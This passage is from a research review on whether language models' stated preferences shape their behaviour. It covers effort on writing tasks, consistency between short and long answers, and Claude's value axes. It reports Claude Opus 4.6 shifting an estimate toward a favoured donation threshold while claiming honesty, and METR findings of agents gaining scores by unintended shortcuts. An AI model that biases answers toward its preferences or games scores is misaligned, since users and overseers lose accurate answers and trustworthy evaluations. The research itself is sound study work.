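Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used tasks with more room for extra effort. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told each model that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work was judged the best. The outcome was either high or low in that model's own ranking. Three other models then compared the work written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes, without knowing about the outcomes.

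The utilities predicted new choices between outcomes with 94.4% accuracy, but they hardly affected the writing:

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort, against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The second row shows that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either. So the models had stable preferences between outcomes but did not work harder for the ones they preferred. This resembles value-policy dissociation, except that the ranking of outcomes comes from the models' choices rather than their activations.

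The third row complicates this conclusion, because the models did write worse when success would pay for something harmful. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the result might be a milder form of refusal, which could occur without any weighing of consequences.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for why models' preferences only weakly affect their performance. Training may make models so helpful that they do their best whoever benefits. Alternatively, the preferences may be learned associations, which produce consistent rankings but have little influence as goals. If the first explanation is right, preferences should matter more when being helpful does not require a particular answer.

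### Estimates that land on the good side

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) studied questions of that kind in *Value Leakage*. In one test, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that a donation will go to a good cause if the estimate is on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it is on the other. The researchers then reverse the rule and compare the estimates.

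Most models gave different estimates depending on which answer helped the good cause. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 needed an estimate of no more than 40 million to support the cause. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model first calculated 54 million. It then adjusted its assumptions, got 48 million, then 41 million, and settled on 36 million. Along the way, it repeatedly insisted it was giving an honest estimate.

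This behavior looks much more like pursuing a goal than the advice on donations does. The model kept revising its assumptions until the result fell on the good side, and different revisions would help if the rule were reversed. A fixed tendency to give low numbers could not explain why the estimates depended on the rule.

But it is unclear whose goal this was. The prompt called one cause good and the other bad, so a model might assume that the user hoped to support the good one. One Qwen model reasoned this way. Betley and colleagues don't claim that the models pursue the same values outside these tests.

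They also report an exploratory test in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This suggests preferences can sometimes affect effort, in contrast to the results on writing and tool use. The size of the effect may depend on the task. A model needs no extra skill to choose a convenient assumption for a vague estimate, but it can't always read a passage more accurately, even if doing so would benefit a charity it prefers.

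### Short answers and long ones

If a model has stable values, they should appear whether it answers in one word or several paragraphs. Nair and Wang (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, using models from five families, everyday dilemmas and a list of 301 values. In one dilemma, Emma has to decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosing it expresses values such as honesty and courage, while keeping it private expresses independence and privacy.

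For short answers, the researchers inferred the models' values from the actions the models chose. For long answers, they asked the models for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with those based on the most preferred values first. They scored each value by how early it appeared on average. If privacy first appeared in the second of ten arguments, its position in that answer was 0.2.

The values inferred from short answers correlated only weakly with those inferred from long ones. Training the models to follow human preferences improved the agreement only modestly.

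Part of the mismatch may come from the measurements, since choosing an action is different from deciding which argument to put first. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Nair and Wang also found weak correlations between long answers that differed only in the number of arguments. Answers with 10 and 20 arguments did agree better with each other than with those with 5. The models were small by current standards, so larger ones may be more consistent.

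A related mismatch appears in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers about possible payoffs, then used those preferences to predict play in the last round. The predictions differed from the observed outcomes, most consistently in how much money the model itself received. A failure to think ahead could not explain the differences, because there were no later rounds to plan for.

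A high coherence score therefore describes a model's choices within one format. Observing a model on long tasks is a better way to learn which strategy it will use on them than relying on one-letter answers.

### Claude's values in use

Companies can also observe what their models do in ordinary conversations. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, extracted 3,307 values from conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They counted as a value any normative consideration, such as transparency, that a response stated or demonstrated.

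In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* reduced these to 339 broader values and examined 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. A Claude model marked each value as present or absent in each conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together and found four main axes:

| Axis | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
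| Deference and caution | Accommodating what the user wants | Guarding against risk and harm |
| Warmth and rigor | Encouragement and care | Accuracy and precision |
| Depth and brevity | Explaining at length | Doing only what the user asked |
| Candor and execution | Being open about uncertainty | Giving a polished, confident answer |

These axes summarise labels on conversations. They are not directions in activation space, unlike the value axis that Jiang and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B.

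The study compared three models. On the first axis, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time. The difference is real but small compared with the variation between conversations. Responses also showed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more rigor in English and Russian.

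The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out two limits. A model from the same family assigned the labels, and the four axes explain only about 15% of the variation left after the researchers accounted for the task, the topic and the user's own values.

The variation that the researchers removed may be more informative about whether a model can judge which strategies suit which ends. Warmth and rigor can both be strategies. Someone who wants to find the flaws in a business plan needs rigor, while someone who has just lost a job may need warmth first. A model that could judge this would change its approach with the user's purpose. The study's controls for task and user values largely remove such changes, though they made sense for its aim of comparing models and languages.

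Even the full variation would show only that Claude's style suits the user's purpose. That match could come from judging what would help or from imitating how people usually reply to such requests. The Decoder notes that Anthropic describes patterns in Claude's responses and does not attribute values to Claude as an agent.

### Seeking a better score

In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that had sought better scores by means nobody intended. Such an agent's behaviour would look the same whether it had compared the available methods and judged the unintended one most likely to raise its score, or was following a habit that training strengthened because similar shortcuts had earned reward.

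A high score would not have to be the agent's final end. As in goal misgeneralisation, an observer may misidentify which outcome the agent is pursuing. The agent might pursue the score for its own sake, or because it takes the score to be what its instructions ask for.

Researchers could test whether the shortcut is a habit by telling the agent about a scoring rule that is unlike any in its training and gives no credit for the shortcut. They would then see whether the agent drops the shortcut before receiving any reward under the new rule.
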